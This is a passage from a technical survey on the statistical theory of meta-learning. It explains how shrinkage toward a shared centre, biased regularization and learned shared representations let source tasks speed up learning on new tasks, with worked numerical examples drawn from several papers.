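where $B$ is the number of bits that describe all the networks together. The digit problems have 2,000 examples per task. If one stores each number in 32 bits, without any of the compression that Zakerinia and colleagues add, the joint description of 950 numbers gives a gap of at most 0.42. A separate description of one task with 400 numbers gives 1.49, which is vacuous. The theorem covers the tasks in the training set and does not bound the transfer risk.

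### When more source data speed up later learning

In the bound $a+b/n$, source tasks can reduce the requirement for a new task to $a$ and no further. Experience with large pre-trained models suggests something stronger, namely that more pre-training data keep improving how quickly the model learns afterwards. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, prove such an effect for regression. Their meta-learner estimates how complex a predictor each source task needs on top of given features. It then chooses the features for which the worst of these complexities is lowest. With $m$ examples per source task and $k$ examples of the target task, the error above the unavoidable noise is at most of order

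$$\left(\frac{k}{\ln k}\right)^{-\beta^*+O(1/(\ln m)^{\gamma})},$$

where $\beta^*$ is the best exponent that any features in the allowed class achieve on all tasks, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant no larger than 1.

The exponent improves slowly as $m$ grows. If $\beta^*=0.8$, $\gamma=1$ and the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is 0.66 for $m=1{,}000$ and 0.73 for $m=1{,}000{,}000$. With 1,000 target examples, this increase in $m$ lowers the expression from 0.038 to 0.027, while the ideal value is 0.019.

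Task variability enters here through an assumption about $Q$. For any given task, the probability of drawing a task whose difficulty is within $t$ of its own must be at least of order $t^{\nu}$. A larger $\nu$ allows difficulties to be spread more thinly, but the number of source tasks must then grow faster, at least as $(\ln m)^{1+\nu\gamma}$. The theorem also restricts the complexity of the feature class, and Fukuchi and colleagues list constructing concrete classes that meet this restriction as an open problem. Until someone finds one, the theorem explains how such scaling could arise but doesn't show that it does in any particular network.

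Some learners can train on an unlimited supply of simulated tasks. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train networks to do statistical estimation on simulated data sets, each a task with a known answer. For a generic network that takes all $m$ examples as one long input, the number of training tasks may have to grow exponentially with $m$. Li and Yang avoid this with a network that processes each example in the same way, averages the results and refines its estimate in repeated passes. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the number of tasks then needs to grow only polynomially with $m$, and nearly linearly under stronger smoothness conditions. It still grows because more examples make the ideal estimate more precise, and the network has to match it more closely. The guarantee for a network trained on finitely many tasks is an average over the task distribution, which the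 user chooses.

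## Tasks scattered around a common centre

Most bounds on the generalization gap leave out how much tasks differ. A bound on the error itself can include these differences, given a measure of the distance between tasks. The simplest approach is to describe each task by a vector of parameters, such as the weights of a linear predictor, and assume that these vectors scatter around a common centre. Task variability is then the variance of the vectors around that centre. Unlike a comparison of the probabilities of events, this measure requires tasks to have parameters.

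### One unknown number per task

Let each task have a single unknown number $\theta$, such as the average exam score at one school. Across tasks, $\theta$ has mean $\mu$, the centre, and variance $t^2$. The learner gets $m$ observations from the target task, each equal to $\theta$ plus noise of variance $s^2$.

A learner that uses only these observations takes their average $\bar y$, which has an expected squared error of $v=s^2/m$. A learner that also knows $\mu$ can move the average part of the way towards it and estimate $(1-q)\bar y+q\mu$. The expected squared error is then

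$$(1-q)^2v+q^2t^2,$$

because the pull dampens the noise but introduces an error when $\theta$ is far from the centre. The best weight on the centre is $q=v/(t^2+v)$, which gives an error of

$$\frac{1}{1/t^2+m/s^2}.$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If $\theta$ and the noise have normal distributions, no other use of the same information does better.

If $s^2=1$ and $m=4$, learning alone has an error of 0.25. With $t^2=0.05$, the learner puts 5/6 of the weight on the centre and the error falls to 0.042. With $t^2=1$, it puts 1/5 of the weight there and the error is 0.20. The two worlds of coins are the extreme cases. In world 1 the coins don't differ, so the learner should put all the weight on the centre. In world 2 the tosses of any one coin have no noise, so after one toss the learner should put no weight on the centre.

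In practice the learner has to estimate $\mu$ as well. Suppose there are $n$ tasks in all, including the target, with $m$ observations each. The average of the $n$ task averages has variance $(t^2+v)/n$ around $\mu$. Its error enters the estimate with weight $q$, which adds $q^2(t^2+v)/n$ and brings the total to

$$v-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac{v^2}{t^2+v}.$$

With ten tasks, estimating the centre adds 0.021 when $t^2=0.05$ and 0.005 when $t^2=1$. The centre is harder to estimate when tasks vary more, but the learner also relies on it less.

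| Variance between tasks $t^2$ | Target task alone | One pooled average for all ten tasks | Shrinkage, known centre | Shrinkage, centre estimated from ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 90 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Pooling works well for identical tasks and very badly for varied ones. Shrinkage with two or more tasks has a lower expected error than learning each task alone for any value of $t^2$, if the learner knows $t^2$ and $s^2$ and sets the weight accordingly.

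This result is an average over tasks, and some individual tasks do worse. With a known centre, pulling the estimate towards it raises the expected error on any task whose squared distance from the centre exceeds $2t^2+v$. If $\theta$ has a normal distribution, this happens for 0.8% of tasks when $t^2=0.05$ and 13% when $t^2=1$. The calculation also assumes that the target task comes from the same distribution as the others. If the centre of its distribution has moved, the learner pulls the estimate towards the wrong point.

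### The limit on what other tasks can contribute

Konobeev and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear regression with $d$ parameters per task. They assume that the parameter vectors are normally distributed with an unknown centre and a known covariance. The last column of the table is the one-dimensional case of their exact formula.

There is also a lower bound for any method that has to work for every possible centre. No such method can reduce the part of the error that remains when the centre is known, or reduce the part added by estimating the centre by more than a factor of $16\sqrt e\approx26$. With ten tasks and $t^2=0.05$, the lowest achievable error is therefore between 0.0425 and the 0.0625 that simple shrinkage reaches. With $t^2=1$ it is between 0.2002 and 0.205, so no method can do much better than simple shrinkage.

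The proof treats every predictor as an estimator of the centre, because any prediction could have come from putting some value of the centre into the shrinkage formula. A limit on how accurately the centre can be estimated from the data therefore also limits the accuracy of every predictor. For unbiased estimates, the limit comes from the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard lower bound on variance. For biased estimates, Konobeev and colleagues use Le Cam's method, which takes two centres that can't be reliably distinguished from the data and shows that any estimator must be inaccurate for at least one of them.

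As the number of tasks grows, only the error with a known centre remains. When the inputs spread evenly over all $d$ directions, this error, as a multiple of the noise variance, is at least

$$\Big(\frac md+\frac{s^2}{t^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Konobeev and colleagues interpret the bracket as an effective sample size. With one parameter, knowing the centre exactly is worth $s^2/t^2$ extra observations of the target task, and this is the most that any number of source tasks can add. With $s^2=1$, the limit is 20 observations when $t^2=0.05$, one when $t^2=1$ and 0.01 when $t^2=100$.

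Learning alone is nearly unbeatable when the variance between tasks, $t^2$, is much larger than $v=s^2/m$, because other tasks can remove at most a fraction $v/(t^2+v)$ of the error of the plain average. Once $t^2$ is nine times $v$, the reduction is at most 10%. The ratio can be that high because the tasks differ widely or because the target task has plenty of data. With 1,000 observations instead of four, learning alone has an error of 0.00100, and knowing the centre lowers it only to 0.00098, even when $t^2=0.05$.

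A lower bound for the worst possible task distribution would be much less informative, since the worst case may be a set of unrelated tasks. Konobeev and colleagues cite a worst-case bound by Lucas and colleagues in which one source example counts for as little as $(2r)^{-d}$ of a target example, where $r$ is the radius of the ball that contains the parameter vectors and $d$ is the number of parameters. With $r=1$ and $d=10$, it could take 1,024 source examples to match one target example. The bound is correct, but it greatly understates how much source data can help when tasks lie close together.

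### Biased regularization

To use the same idea for predictors with many parameters, one can add a penalty for moving away from a chosen vector $h$. On a task with $m$ examples, the learner minimizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\ell(\langle\theta,x_j\rangle,y_j)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-h\|^2.$$

This is *biased regularization*, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it pulls the solution toward $h$. Ordinary regularization has $h=0$. In the one-number example with squared loss, setting $h=\mu$ and $\lambda=2s^2/(mt^2)$ gives exactly the shrinkage rule above.

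Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, analyse a learner that goes through the examples one at a time and takes a small step to reduce the penalized loss at each. Let $\theta_P$ be the best parameters for task $P$, and let $V_h$ be the root-mean-square distance from $h$ to $\theta_P$ over the task distribution. The inputs have length at most $R$, and the loss is convex and changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the prediction. With a suitable $\lambda$, the transfer risk then exceeds the average risk of the $\theta_P$ by at most

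$$2RL\,V_h\sqrt{\frac{\ln m+1}{m}}.$$

The proof adds two sources of error. The penalty on the distance from $h$ to the best parameters adds $\lambda V_h^2/2$ on average. Learning from only $m$ examples adds at most $2R^2L^2(\ln m+1)/(\lambda m)$, which falls as $\lambda$ rises because a stronger penalty makes the result depend less on the sample. The bound is the sum of these two terms at the best $\lambda$, which makes them equal.

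For $h=0$, which Denevi and colleagues treat as learning each task independently, $V_0^2$ is the second moment of the parameters around zero. For $h=\mu$, it becomes their variance around the centre, $V^2$. Since

$$V_0^2=V^2+\|\mu\|^2,$$

the gain is large when the centre is far from zero compared with the spread around it. If every parameter has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the second moment is 17 times the variance, and moving $h$ from zero to the centre divides the bound by $\sqrt{17}\approx4.1$. If the centre happens to be zero, there is no gain however similar the tasks are, because ordinary regularization already pulls towards the right place. So the size of the advantage depends partly on what "learning alone" means. The plain average in the school example pulls towards nothing at all.

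A ratio of upper bounds also need not equal the ratio of the errors. This bound is proportional to $V_h$ for every $m$, but in the exact calculation for squared loss, the spread of the tasks stops mattering once $m$ is large. Denevi and colleagues expect a substantial benefit only when each task has few examples.

They learn the centre by a similar procedure one level up. After each source task, the algorithm moves $h$ a little towards the parameters with which the learner finished that task. The guarantee with the learned centre is

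$$2\sqrt2\,RL\,V\sqrt{\frac{\ln m+1}{m}}+RL\,\|\mu\|\sqrt{\frac2n\Big(1+\frac{4(\ln m+1)}{m}\Big)}.$$

With $R=L=1$, a centre at distance 1 from zero, $V=0.1$ and 100 examples per task, the bound is 0.48 for independent learning and 0.05 for a known centre. With a learned centre, it is 0.56 after ten tasks, 0.22 after a hundred and 0.12 after a thousand. It takes 15 tasks for this bound to fall below the one for independent learning. The extra error in the bound from learning the centre falls as $1/\sqrt n$ here, compared with $1/n$ in the school example, where the learner knows the noise and the spread and can average directly.

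Denevi and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with 30 parameters, a centre equal to 4 in every coordinate and ten examples per task. As the number of tasks grew, the learned centre substantially improved on $h=0$. It also helped on a survey in which 180 people rated personal computers, with each person as a task and eight training examples per person. *Meta-learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cella, Lazaric and Pontil, 2020) shows that variance replaces the second moment in the same way for learners that choose which option to try and see only that option's reward.

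A learner with a fixed number $N$ of observations can spread them over many tasks or concentrate them on a few. In the school example, the estimated centre has variance $(mt^2+s^2)/N$, so one observation from each of $N$ schools is best. One observation per task is not best for every method. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?*, study MAML on linear tasks whose parameters are normally distributed around a centre. MAML also needs held-out examples, and the best number of data points per task settles at a constant as $N$ grows. In image classification experiments, this constant was about 7 on one benchmark and about 10 on another.

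### Tasks that arrive one after another

Similar results hold without any task distribution. In *online* learning, the learner chooses parameters, suffers a loss, sees the loss function and chooses again. Its *regret* on a task is its total loss over $m$ rounds minus the total loss of $\theta^*$, the best fixed parameters for those rounds. Gradient descent that starts at $h$ and uses step size $\eta$ has regret of at most

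$$\frac{\|\theta^*-h\|^2}{2\eta}+\eta G^2m,$$

where $G$ limits the slope of the losses. The starting point plays the same part as the centre of a penalty. When the losses are linear, gradient descent from $h$ chooses exactly the parameters that minimize the past losses plus $\|\theta-h\|^2/(2\eta)$. A small step size therefore corresponds to a strong pull.

If $h$ is the mean of the tasks' best parameters and $V$ is now their root-mean-square distance from it, the best step size gives an average regret per task of at most $\sqrt2\,GV\sqrt m$. When each task is learned alone, the radius of the whole set of allowed parameters replaces $V$ in this bound. With $G=1$, $m=100$ rounds, $V=0.1$ and a radius of 1, the bound is about 1.4, compared with 14 when each task is learned alone.

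The learner knows neither the mean nor $V$ at the start. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, start each task from the average of the previous tasks' best parameters. They begin with a low estimate of the spread and raise it whenever a task falls outside it. Their regret bound depends on the largest distance between the best parameters of any two tasks. They show that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions about the tasks.

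The largest distance is sensitive to outliers. If 99 tasks have the same best parameters and one lies at distance 1 from them, the largest distance is 1 but $V$ is only about 0.1. A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019), gives a bound in terms of $V$. Its algorithm treats each finished task's regret bound as a loss function and adjusts the starting point and the step size to keep these losses low. The bound includes an extra term for not knowing $V$ in advance, which vanishes as the number of tasks $n$ grows, at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ when $V$ stays fixed. The regret does not vanish with $n$, because every new task has its own best parameters to find.

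When the tasks come from a task distribution, these regret bounds become bounds on the transfer risk of order $V/\sqrt m$, plus terms that vanish as the number of tasks grows. Here $V$ measures the spread of the parameters that best fit each task's *sample*, so it includes sampling noise. In the school example with $t^2=0.05$ and four observations per school, the sample averages have variance 0.30, and $V^2$ would be 0.25 even if the schools were identical. Denevi and colleagues measure the spread of the true parameters, so one can't compare the two bounds by their formulas alone.

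### Choosing the strength of the pull from other tasks

The best $\lambda$ depends on the spread of the tasks, which Denevi and colleagues' theorem assumes is known. The learner can instead fit every source task with many values of $\lambda$, measure each fit on held-out *validation* examples and keep the value with the lowest average loss across tasks. Balcan, Goyal and Sharma (2025), in *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, bound how much worse this choice is than the best $\lambda$ for the task distribution. They point out that for any fixed $\lambda$ there are tasks on which the validation error is arbitrarily high, so $\lambda$ can only be judged by its average error over tasks.

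Earlier bounds for this problem held for all distributions and grew with the number of parameters, as $\sqrt{d/n}$. Balcan and colleagues assume that the examples within a task are independent. For *ridge regression*, which penalizes squared length, and inputs whose coordinates are independent and not too concentrated, they obtain a bound of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(n^{2/d}+\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)}\Big)$$

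when each task has at least $6d$ training examples. With $d=1{,}000$, $n=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, and with all constants ignored, the earlier bound is 3.2 and the new one 0.38. Most of this improvement doesn't require a well-behaved distribution, though. Balcan and colleagues also derive a bound for ridge regression that holds for every distribution and grows only as $\sqrt{\ln d}$, which comes to 0.31 for the same numbers.

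The case for using the distribution is stronger for the *elastic net*, which adds a penalty on the absolute values of the parameters. Growth with $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable for this method in the worst case, but the new bound does not grow with $\sqrt d$ when the inputs have independent coordinates and light tails and the number of training examples per task exceeds a multiple of $d$ plus a logarithmic term.

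Task variability enters the ridge bound through the typical length of the parameter vectors. More training examples reduce the effect of noise but leave a term proportional to this length, which shrinks only with more tasks or more validation examples. Balcan and colleagues therefore advise putting a larger share of each task's examples into validation when tasks differ widely.

Length is again distance from zero, so the paper also considers a penalty on $\|\theta-\hat\mu\|^2$, where $\hat\mu$ is an estimated centre. The proof then replaces length with distance from the true centre $\mu$, although the theorem as printed still contains the length. The proof also adds a term proportional to $\|\hat\mu-\mu\|$, which shrinks only if the estimate of the centre improves. All these results concern the choice of $\lambda$. When tasks are so varied that the best $\lambda$ is close to zero, a learner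 can find that value accurately and still gain almost nothing from the other tasks.

### Different spread in different directions

A single variance treats all parameters alike, but tasks may agree closely on some parameters and differ widely on others. Suppose there are two parameters with variances 0.01 and 1 between tasks, a known centre, and four observations of each parameter with noise variance 1. Estimating each task separately gives an expected total squared error of 0.50. The best common weight on the centre reduces it to 0.33. Using a separate weight for each parameter reduces it to 0.21, because the learner can pull the first parameter strongly towards the centre and the second only slightly.

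With many parameters, the *covariance matrix* of the task parameters contains their variances and shows which of them vary together. Jin, Balasubramanian and Paul (2024), in *Meta-Learning with Generalized Ridge Regression*, study how to use this matrix when the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples in the new task and both grow in proportion. In their setting, which statisticians call a random-effects model, the parameter vectors are random draws from a distribution, not necessarily normal, with mean zero and unknown covariance $\Omega/d$. The learner uses the penalty $\lambda\,\theta^\top A^{-1}\theta$ with some matrix $A$, which penalizes $\theta$ less in directions where $A$ is large.

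Jin and colleagues calculate the exact limit of the prediction error and prove that $A=\Omega$ minimizes the error. The best $\lambda$ is then the noise variance times the ratio of parameters to examples. Konobeev and colleagues derive the same penalty for normal distributions, so this form of shrinkage doesn't depend on normality.

Estimating $\Omega$ takes far more tasks than estimating a centre, because a covariance matrix has about $d^2/2$ separate entries and a centre has only $d$ coordinates. The estimator that Jin and colleagues analyse converges if the number of tasks grows faster than $d^2$, so with 100 parameters the relevant scale is 10,000 tasks. A fixed share of the tasks must also have more examples than parameters. If most entries of the matrix are zero, fewer tasks suffice.

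Konobeev and colleagues estimate the centre, the covariance and the noise together with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating each task's parameters from the current centre and covariance, and re-estimating the centre and covariance from those parameters. In simulations, the method's error approached their lower bound as tasks were added, even when each task had fewer examples than parameters. They do not prove that it always does. On exam results from 139 schools, the method beat ordinary regression but did about as well as biased regularization with a single $\lambda$, so estimating the covariance added little on those data.

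A compromise that takes less computation is to learn one step size per parameter. In the method of Khodak and colleagues, parameters that usually move far from the starting point during a task get larger steps on the next one. When they trained an image classifier this way, the later layers of the network got larger steps than the early layers that extract features. With one example per class, using these step sizes in Reptile instead of the usual rule raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.7% on a benchmark of small images but lowered it from 89.4% to 86.7% on a benchmark of handwritten characters.

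In the extreme case, tasks differ in only $r$ of the $d$ directions and agree exactly in the others. The lower bound of Konobeev and colleagues then scales as $r/m$ once the centre is known and $m$ is large, compared with $d/m$ for learning each task alone. If tasks have 100 parameters but differ in only five directions, a new task needs about a twentieth of the data it would need alone, however far apart the tasks lie along those five. Learning the covariance of the task parameters in this case means learning a representation that the tasks share.

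## Tasks that share a representation, and why varied tasks help

When tasks scatter around a common centre, greater scatter leaves the source tasks with less to contribute. The opposite can happen when tasks share a set of directions instead of a centre. Suppose each task is a linear regression on $d$ inputs, with a weight vector of the form

$$\theta_i=B\alpha_i.$$

The unknown $d\times r$ matrix $B$ is the same for every task. Its columns are the shared features, and they are perpendicular unit vectors. The vector $\alpha_i$ holds task $i$'s $r$ coordinates. All the weight vectors therefore lie in one $r$-dimensional subspace, though they may be far apart within it.

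### Directions that no source task uses

Let $r=2$, with columns $b_1$ and $b_2$, and suppose that every source task's weight vector is a multiple of $b_1$. The outcomes are then $y=a_i\langle b_1,x\rangle$ plus noise. The distribution of the source data doesn't depend on $b_2$, so no amount of source data can identify $b_2$. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, use this kind of example to show that a learner can't recover $B$ without some condition on the tasks. With $d=100$, a random guess at $b_2$ captures on average 1/99 of its squared length. If the learner uses only its two features, it will miss almost all of a new task whose weight vector points along $b_2$, however many examples of that task it gets.

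To measure how well the source tasks cover the subspace, one can use their second-moment matrix

$$\Lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\alpha_i^\top.$$

For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top\Lambda v$ is the average squared component of the tasks' weight vectors along $v$. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$, written $\nu$, is this average for the direction the tasks cover worst. *Task diversity* here means a large $\nu$. If all weight vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues add to 1, so $\nu$ is at most $1/r$.

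Diversity in this sense differs from variance around a centre. If $r=1$, identical tasks have the highest possible $\nu$, because there is only one direction to cover. In general, $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the $\alpha_i$ plus $\mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is their mean. The term $\mu\mu^\top$ covers at most one direction, so the tasks must vary in at least $r-1$ directions for $\nu$ to be positive.

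### Why the smallest eigenvalue appears in the denominator

Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let $P$ be the projection that removes the part of a vector in the learned subspace, which is the span of the learned features. On a task with coordinates $\alpha$, the best predictor that uses these features has squared error $\|PB\alpha\|^2$ above the noise. Let $s$ be the sine of the largest angle between the learned subspace and the true one.

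1. The average error over the source tasks, $E$, is at least $\nu s^2$, because the source tasks give every direction a weight of at least $\nu$.
2. The error on a new task is at most $\|\alpha\|^2s^2$.
3. So the error on a new task is at most $\|\alpha\|^2E/\nu$.

A mistake in a direction that the source tasks barely use adds little to $E$, so training does little to correct it.

Suppose $r=2$ and 99% of the tasks' squared length lies along $b_1$, so $\nu=0.01$. If training brings the average source error down to 0.001, $s^2$ can still be 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. A new task of length 1 along $b_2$ then has an error of 0.1, a hundred times the source average. If the source tasks covered both directions equally, $\nu$ would be 0.5 and the error on any new task of length 1 would be at most 0.002.

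How much source data it takes to find the subspace depends on the method. Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse a simple one, which averages the matrices $y^2xx^\top$ over all source examples and keeps the $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Outcomes tend to be large when the input has a large component along the task's weight vector, so the shared directions stand out. For normally distributed inputs, noise variance 1 and weight vectors of length 1, the average has expected value

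$$2I+2B\Lambda B^\top.$$

In the lopsided case, the expected eigenvalue is 3.98 along $b_1$, 2.02 along $b_2$ and 2 in all other directions. Random fluctuations must be well below 0.02 to distinguish $b_2$ from those other directions. With equal coverage, the expected eigenvalue would be 3 along both shared directions.

The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about the eigenvectors of a perturbed matrix, bounds $s$ by the size of the fluctuations divided by the gap, here $2\nu$. With $N$ source examples in total, the fluctuations are of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, so $s^2$ is at most of order $d/(\nu^2N)$. The lopsided tasks therefore need 2,500 times as many examples as the balanced ones to guarantee the same bound on $s^2$.

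That may overstate the harm from lopsided tasks. The lower bound shows only that, in the worst case, no method can bring $s^2$ below the order of the larger of $1/(\nu N)$ and $dr/N$. With $d=100$ and constants ignored, the upper and lower bounds are $400/N$ and $200/N$ for the balanced tasks, but $1{,}000{,}000/N$ and $200/N$ for the lopsided ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call the exact dependence on $\nu$ an important and challenging research question.

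### The theorem of Du and colleagues

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, reached a similar result at the same time for ordinary least squares. Their learner chooses the features and the output weights of all $n$ source tasks together, so as to minimize the total squared error on $m$ examples per task. It then keeps the features and fits $r$ output weights to $k$ examples of the target task. The theorem makes these assumptions:

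- **Model.** Every task, including the target, follows the linear model above, with independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The lengths of the $\alpha_i$ lie between two positive constants.
- **Inputs.** They have mean zero and, after rescaling to unit covariance, are $\rho^2$-subgaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\rho^2$.
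- **Input coverage.** For some $c>0$, the inputs of every source task have at least $c$ times the variance of the target inputs in every direction.
- **Task diversity.** $\nu$ is at least a constant times $1/r$.
- **Target task.** Its coordinates $\alpha$ are random, and the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[\alpha\alpha^\top]$ is at most a constant times $1/r$.
- **Sample sizes.** $2r\le\min(d,n)$ and $cm\ge k$. Also, $m$ is at least a large constant times $\rho^4(d+\ln(n/\delta))$, and $k$ is at least a large constant times $\rho^4(r+\ln(1/\delta))$.

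Let $\kappa$ be the largest eigenvalue of any source task's input covariance divided by the smallest. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, the expected excess risk on the target task is at most a constant times

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{rd\,\ln(\kappa m)}{c\,nm}+\frac{r+\ln(1/\delta)}{k}\right).$$

The excess risk is the loss above that of the true weights, and the expectation is over the target's $\alpha$. With $d=100$, $r=5$, 100 source tasks of 1,000 examples each, 200 target examples, $\delta=0.05$ and all constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.075, of which 0.035 is for the features and 0.040 for the output weights. The rate for learning the target alone, $d/k$, gives 0.5. For a fixed target task, which may lie in a direction the learned features capture poorly, Du and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which is 0.24 here.

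All $nm$ source examples count towards learning the features. Earlier bounds for new tasks, such as the one in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), contain a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ that more examples per task can't reduce. Without further assumptions this term is unavoidable, because each task might just repeat a single example, and the copies would add no information. The conditions on inputs and diversity rule out such cases. But the theorem also has a strong requirement that $m$ exceed $d$, so each source task has enough data for a learner to fit it alone. The eigenvalue method of Tripuraneni and colleagues can work with a handful of examples per task if the number of tasks is of order $dr$, up to logarithms.

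A few months later, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the diversity condition beyond linear models and squared loss. They call source tasks $(\nu,\varepsilon)$-diverse if, for every alternative set of features,

$$\text{worst extra loss on a target task}\ \le\ \frac{\text{average extra loss on the source tasks}}{\nu}+\varepsilon.$$

This turns the third step of the argument above into a definition. If the shared features have complexity $b$ and each task's output layer has complexity $a$, the excess risk on a new task is at most of order

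$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{a+b/n}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac ak},$$

up to logarithms, which is Baxter's $a+b/n$ with a penalty for poor coverage. For logistic regression, and for neural networks whose tasks differ only in a linear output layer, $\nu$ is again proportional to the smallest eigenvalue. In other models it can be harder to interpret. In one example, the tasks share a single direction and each applies its own increasing function to it. The guarantee then covers only target functions close to a weighted average of the source functions, and the proof ensures only that $\nu$ is at least $1/n$.

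### When target tasks resemble the source tasks

The division by $\nu$ accounts for target tasks that rely on poorly covered directions. Such tasks are rare if the target tasks have the same second-moment matrix as the source tasks. The average approximation error on new tasks is then $E$, with no division by $\nu$. In the lopsided example, this average is 0.001, even though a task along $b_2$ has an error of 0.1.

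Another theorem by Du and colleagues covers this situation, for features without a fixed dimension. It assumes that the target weights are normally distributed, with second moments that match those of the source weights. The smallest eigenvalue does not appear by itself in the bound. For source weights of length 1, the main part of the bound is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$. With two shared directions, the sum is 1.41 for equal coverage and 1.09 for the 99% case. Less varied source tasks make this bound slightly smaller, because the learner has less to find and the target tasks seldom require the direction that the source tasks rarely cover.

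### When shared features are worth learning

Learned features change the error on the target task from order $d/k$ to order $s^2+r/k$. If the target task has plenty of data, $s^2$ may be larger than $d/k$, and the learner would do better to ignore the source tasks. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that, for well-spread source tasks, the ratio of source examples to target examples should be well above $r/\nu$, which is 25 when $r=5$ and $\nu=1/5$.

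In their simulations with $d=100$ and $r=5$, regression on the target alone did significantly better than regression on learned features when there were five examples per source task and 2,500 target examples. With 25 examples per source task and 25 target examples, the learned features helped.

Maurer and colleagues compare shared and separate learning for halfspace classifiers without label noise. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the vectors that define the tasks lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace. They prove an upper bound on the error with learned features and a lower bound for any method that learns each task alone and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Shared features are certain to win when

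$$r\ll m\ll d\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\gg r^2d.$$

For a shared representation to help, each task must have enough examples to fit $r$ numbers but too few to fit $d$, and there must be enough tasks to find the subspace. Maurer and colleagues consider shared features not worth the extra computation if the inputs themselves have only about $r$ dimensions.

The bounds guarantee an advantage from shared features only in a region far from practical settings. With $d=100{,}000$, $r=2$, 10,000 examples per task and a failure probability of 0.0001 for each bound, a billion tasks give an upper bound of 0.293 with shared features, just below the lower bound of 0.299 without them. With 100 million tasks, the upper bound is 0.44 and the comparison is inconclusive. Maurer and colleagues attribute the distance from practice partly to loose estimates in the proofs. In their experiments, with $d=50$ and at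 most 150 tasks of at most 150 examples, the advantage appeared in a region of the same shape as the guaranteed one.

They also gave the learner the wrong number of features. When the tasks shared two features and the learner was allowed five, the advantage of sharing shrank slightly. When the tasks shared five and the learner was allowed only two, performance was much worse, although sharing still beat separate learning in the same region as before. Having too few features to express how the tasks vary is therefore a more serious problem than having too many.

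### Spread inside and outside the shared subspace

The weights of real tasks are unlikely to lie exactly in a small subspace. *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization* (Datta, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with variance 1 in each of $r$ shared directions and with a smaller variance $\varphi$ in each of the others. It uses "task diversity" to mean $\varphi$, the variation outside the shared subspace, whereas Tripuraneni and colleagues use the term for how well the tasks cover that subspace.

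The main experiment used 100 weights, ten shared directions and 100 source tasks with 50 examples each. A Bayesian learner estimated the subspace and $\varphi$ from the source tasks, then used them as a prior on new tasks. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in new outcomes that the learner's predictions explained.

| Variance $\varphi$ in each outside direction | Share of task variance inside the subspace | $R^2$ on new tasks |
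|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

With a variance of 0.20 each, the 90 outside directions together hold more variance than the ten shared ones. At this level the learner hardly recovered the subspace. Predictions from the ten shared directions alone could explain only about 36% of the variance, so the learner must have picked up much of the rest from the new task's own examples.

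Because a larger $\varphi$ also raises the total variance, Datta and colleagues ran a second test that held the total at about 11.8. They used two, five or ten shared directions, which put 17%, 42% and 85% of the variance inside the subspace. Recovery of the subspace got worse as this share fell. Prediction was about equally good at 42% and 85% but much worse at 17%. Total spread alone therefore doesn't determine performance, but the number of shared directions changed along with the share, so the test can't fully separate their effects.

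The shrinkage formula for tasks around a common centre helps explain why the two kinds of spread have different effects. Suppose the learner knows the subspace and all the variances, and estimates one number separately for each of 100 directions, using 50 observations per direction with noise variance 1. Five of the directions are shared. Learning the target task alone gives a total error of 2.

| Variance in each shared direction | Variance in each outside direction | Error in the 5 shared directions | Error in the 95 outside directions |
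|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 1.58 |

For a learner that already knows the structure, no kind of spread between tasks lowers the error. Spread inside the subspace barely raises the error, because the learner estimates those five numbers from the target data anyway. Spread outside the subspace removes the reason for pulling the other 95 numbers towards zero.

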